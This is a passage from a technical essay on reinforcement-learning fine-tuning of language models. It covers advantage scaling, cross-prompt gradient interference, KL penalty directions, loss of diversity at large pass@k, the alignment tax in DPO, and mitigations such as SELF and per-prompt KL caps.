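Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, work out the side effect of one small step. If training updates the network on answer y to prompt x, the log-probability of answer y′ to another prompt x′ changes by about

η · A(x, y) · ⟨∇_θ log π_θ(y|x), ∇_θ log π_θ(y′|x′)⟩,

where η is the step size and the angle brackets mean the inner product of the two gradients. In a tabular policy, the inner product is zero whenever the prompts differ. In a real network it can have either sign. The advantage multiplies the whole expression, so a rescaling that doubles a prompt's advantages also doubles its side effects.

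These effects seem to grow as training goes on. Ge and colleagues found that gradients from different prompts were nearly orthogonal early in training and more strongly coupled later. Nguyen and colleagues found that as training progressed, each update had a larger effect on the probabilities of answers outside the batch.

*ReSI-Math* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model trained on one problem at a time. Practice on one problem raised the model's score on it from 11 correct answers out of 16 to all 16, but lowered its score on a family of problems it had already mastered from 64 out of 64 to 23.

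In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested whether easier problems interfere with learning hard ones. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 256 hard problems, none of which it had solved in 128 attempts, and compared this with training on the same problems plus 256 that it solved about 30 percent of the time. With the easier problems added, pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first but levelled off lower. Adding problems with a 60 percent success rate instead left even more of the hard ones unsolved. The fast start suggests that the extra problems did more than take up space in each batch, which should have slowed progress from the beginning. In a smaller test with only two problems, an unrelated easier problem greatly delayed learning on the hard one, while a closely related problem did less harm. Qu and colleagues define advantages that are centred but not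 divided by the standard deviation, so the interference does not require that division.

### The KL penalty as a way of keeping skills

Balashankar and colleagues argue in an appendix that the KL penalty makes the model both earn reward and keep performing the task it learned in supervised fine-tuning. For a log-linear model, which computes log-odds from fixed features, they aim to prove that the penalized objective has the same optimum as reward plus the original fine-tuning loss.

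Their proof works for the KL in the opposite direction from the one in the standard objective. In that direction,

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = E_{π_ref}[log π_ref(y|x)] − E_{π_ref}[log π(y|x)].

The first term is constant, and the second is the loss for supervised training on answers written by the reference policy, so applying this penalty amounts to rehearsing old answers while learning new ones. The two directions of the KL penalty nearly agree while the policy stays close to the reference, but they differ greatly when the policy abandons some of the reference's answers. Suppose the reference policy uses two methods equally often and training reduces one of them to 0.1 percent. The standard penalty is then about 0.69 nats, which is roughly its maximum even if the method disappears entirely. The penalty in the opposite direction is 2.8 nats and grows without limit as the method's share approaches zero.

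Either penalty covers only the prompts on which training computes it, so a penalty on chat prompts protects mathematics only as far as its effect carries over through the shared network. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes training models on one of these domains and then the other, resetting the reference policy in between. The second stage usually reduced performance in the first domain, even though the new reference had already learned it. The order also mattered. Starting with mathematics left the model 9.6 points worse at chat than chat training alone, while starting with chat lowered mathematics performance by only 1.3 points.

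### Where movement buys the least

If movement on any prompt can do harm elsewhere, a developer should ask how much reward each nat of movement gains. With z-scores and β = 1, gaining a point of reward takes one nat on the punctuation exercise (prompt A) and a quarter of a nat on the meal plan (prompt B). Ranks have the same fault as z-scores. Both are equal-movement rules, which require the most movement per point of reward on prompts where the answers are already nearly equal in quality.

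With raw rewards and β = 1, the policy moves half a nat per point of reward gained on both prompts, but it moves much further on prompts with extreme scores. If ten prompts have rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and an eleventh has a standard deviation of 6, the policy moves half a nat on each of the ten and 18 nats on the eleventh, which is 78 percent of the total. If a reward-model error caused the eleventh prompt's wide spread, most of the total movement brings no improvement.

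This accounting is rough because KL measures how much the model's outputs change on the training prompt, not how much damage the update does on other prompts. Even a small change can teach the model a bad habit that carries over to other prompts, and a large one does no harm if its gradient is orthogonal to theirs.

### More right answers, fewer solvable problems

The main evidence of lost variety comes from comparing models before and after training when each gets many attempts per problem (large k). In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with checker rewards did better on the first attempt, but the untrained models overtook them given enough attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In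 another run, first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, since an untrained model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The untrained model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

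Later work narrows the finding. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested nine public models and found that none showed a statistically reliable crossover at the usual token limits after correction for multiple tests. These limits distort the comparison because untrained models write longer answers and reach the limit more often. At 8,000 tokens, one untrained model left 31 percent of its answers unfinished, compared with 12 percent for its trained version. Yang then raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems. The table shows the change from the starting model, in percentage points.

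| Trained model | First attempt | 128 attempts | Reliable crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

ProRL's developers trained it for unusually long and argued that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. It had the largest gain on the first attempt, but its score with 128 attempts still fell. Changing what the model practises on may help more than training for longer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that teacher guidance on a few problems at the edge of a model's ability improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training.

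All four models in the table are better after training for someone who asks each question only once. The loss matters to a developer who can sample many answers and check them, or who plans further training that depends on rare successes.

A weak KL penalty doesn't prevent it. When Yue and colleagues added one with β = 0.001, first-try accuracy hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower. Yang trained four GRPO runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, one of them with a weak penalty. All four fell behind the original model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. Supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

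### How easy prompts contribute

Ordinary policy-gradient training favours the correct answers that the model already gives most often. Suppose a tabular policy solves a problem by method 1 with probability 0.6 and by method 2 with probability 0.2, and fails otherwise. Both methods have the same advantage, 0.2. The policy gradient changes an answer's score (its unnormalized log-probability) by its probability times its advantage, which is 0.12 for method 1 and 0.04 for method 2. Method 1 therefore becomes more likely relative to method 2, although neither is better, whereas the formula for the optimal policy would have kept the ratio of their probabilities at three to one.

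This pull fades as the success rate p approaches 1, because the advantage of a correct answer is 1 − p. Dividing by the standard deviation slows the fading. At p = 0.99 with very large groups, the advantage is 0.01 without division and 0.1 with it. Division has less effect when groups are small.

The preference can then spread to other prompts. Nguyen and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-Math models, which solve problems either in ordinary language or by writing code. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems at first, and training gradually made the models stop using code. But code had been more accurate on Minerva, so the models got worse at problems they had previously solved with code.

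Nguyen and colleagues describe a "winner-take-all" process in which easy problems improve at the expense of hard ones. As evidence, they show that the starting model's correct solutions became less probable during training. That probability can fall even while the success rate rises, because a policy that concentrates on one correct method gives less probability to the others. However, the measure did correlate with changes in pass@128, which is better evidence of harm.

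In Yang's results, hard prompts improved on average. The loss at large k came from the 2 to 3 percent of prompts on which the model had locked onto one repeated wrong answer. For example, the starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after ProRL's training it succeeded in 105 attempts on one and in none on the other. The trained models still failed on most of the locked prompts when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

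A weight based only on the success rate would have been the same for those two problems before training. Once a prompt is locked, every answer in its group fails, so z-scores and MaxRL's weights give it no training signal. Preventing this requires tracking each prompt during training and acting before its last successes disappear.

### Skills lost in preference training

Developers of early chat models called a similar loss the "alignment tax". *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on InstructGPT. InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3 but did worse on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates reduced these losses more than strengthening the KL penalty did, which fits the point that the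 penalty protects only the prompts it covers.

Kim and colleagues asked which preference pairs cause the loss of general capability in DPO. They measured how strongly the starting model favoured one answer, using the difference in average log-probability per token between the two answers. They sorted the pairs into four groups by the size of this margin, weighting its two directions separately, and trained on each group. The table shows the drop in average general benchmark scores and the gain in accuracy at ranking preferred answers higher, both in percentage points.

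| Size of the starting model's margin | Skills lost | Preference accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.08 | 3.33 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Largest | 0.84 | 3.33 |

For the same gain, prompts with the largest margins caused ten times as much capability loss as those with the smallest, although every loss was below one point. A large margin can mean that the model already strongly prefers the right answer or that it strongly prefers the wrong one. Kim and colleagues expect both to cause forgetting, the first because training changes the model while teaching it little, and the second because training has to reverse a strong preference. The table groups the two cases together, so it doesn't show which does more harm.

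At a given β, DPO gives every pair the same initial weight, even if the model already ranks the pair correctly.

Average scores can also hide uneven losses across tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a length-normalized form of DPO reduces performance on some tasks more than others.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to isolate how the per-prompt divisor affects forgetting or pass@k at large k. Ge et al. and Hou varied the divisor but compared only accuracy on mathematics. Yue et al. found only slight differences in pass@256 among six algorithms, including GRPO and RLOO. But those algorithms differ in more than the divisor, and the groups of eight they used limit the divisor's effect.

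Two studies come closer. Li and colleagues found that removing the division made chat answers better and more varied. But in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, training without the division reduced the share of correctly formatted answers from 4.7 percent to zero.

A direct test would train the same model on the same prompts in separate runs, using raw rewards, a batch-wide divisor, per-prompt z-scores and ranks. It would need groups of perhaps 64 answers so that the divisors could differ substantially. It should compare the models at equal average KL, because comparing them after equal numbers of steps would mix the effect of how pressure is divided among prompts with the effect of its total amount. A further run could shuffle the divisors among prompts. If the shuffled divisors did as much damage as the real ones, the cause would be uneven step sizes rather than which prompts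 receive more pressure.

The researchers would then measure KL on every training prompt, success over hundreds of attempts on new problems, and skills that were not trained. Using more prompts helps more than collecting more answers to each. A million answers would detect one of the losses Yang studied 88 percent of the time if spread over 4,000 prompts, but only 49 percent of the time if spread over 1,000.

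### Leaving the rewards alone

A developer can also reduce waste without rescaling anything. Nguyen and colleagues' method, SELF, skips problems that the model already solves with its most likely answer. Unlike DAPO's filter, which removes only unanimous groups, SELF removes prompts that would still have produced an update. It also reverses the direction of the standard KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of Minerva problems solved with one attempt and with 256.

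| Model | Before training | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 16.8 / 70.7 | 24.0 / 65.1 | 23.1 / 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 11.6 / 66.9 | 29.4 / 60.7 | 30.4 / 71.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.3 / 49.3 | 15.8 / 50.7 | 17.0 / 57.4 |

SELF kept nearly all of GRPO's first-try gain and beat GRPO at 256 attempts with every model. Because SELF makes two changes at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from skipping solved problems. Skipping them also means that training on other prompts can make the model worse at them, as happened in *ReSI-Math*, because the reward no longer counteracts the decline. Keeping the skipped problems in the KL term would guard against this.

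Early stopping is simpler. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' runs, pass@256 fell below the starting model's after about 300 steps while first-try accuracy was still rising. Stopping there would have preserved variety but given up the later gains in accuracy. Early stopping also ends training on every prompt at once, and hard prompts often need the longest training, as MaxRL's late lead over GRPO suggested.

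A third option is to cap the KL on each prompt. PPO and GRPO already clip large changes in probability, but only for answers in the current batch. Nguyen and colleagues found that the frequency of changes beyond the clipping range stayed steady within the batch but rose outside it.

For Gaussian rewards, a true cap would not affect prompts below the limit and would act like z-scoring above it. With β = 1 and a cap of one nat, A would still move 0.125 nats. B would move one nat instead of two and keep 71 percent of its gain, and the prompt with a standard deviation of 6 would move one nat instead of 18. The cap avoids inflating small differences and keeps extreme scores from accounting for most of the movement.

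With 0/1 rewards, however, the same cap would hold back the prompts with the most to gain. Raising a success rate from p to 100 percent takes at least log(1/p) nats. A prompt that starts at 50 percent needs only 0.69 nats, so the cap never affects mid-difficulty prompts. A prompt that starts at 1 percent needs at least 4.6 nats, and the cap would stop it at about 36 percent. A cap for 0/1 rewards should therefore be looser on harder prompts.
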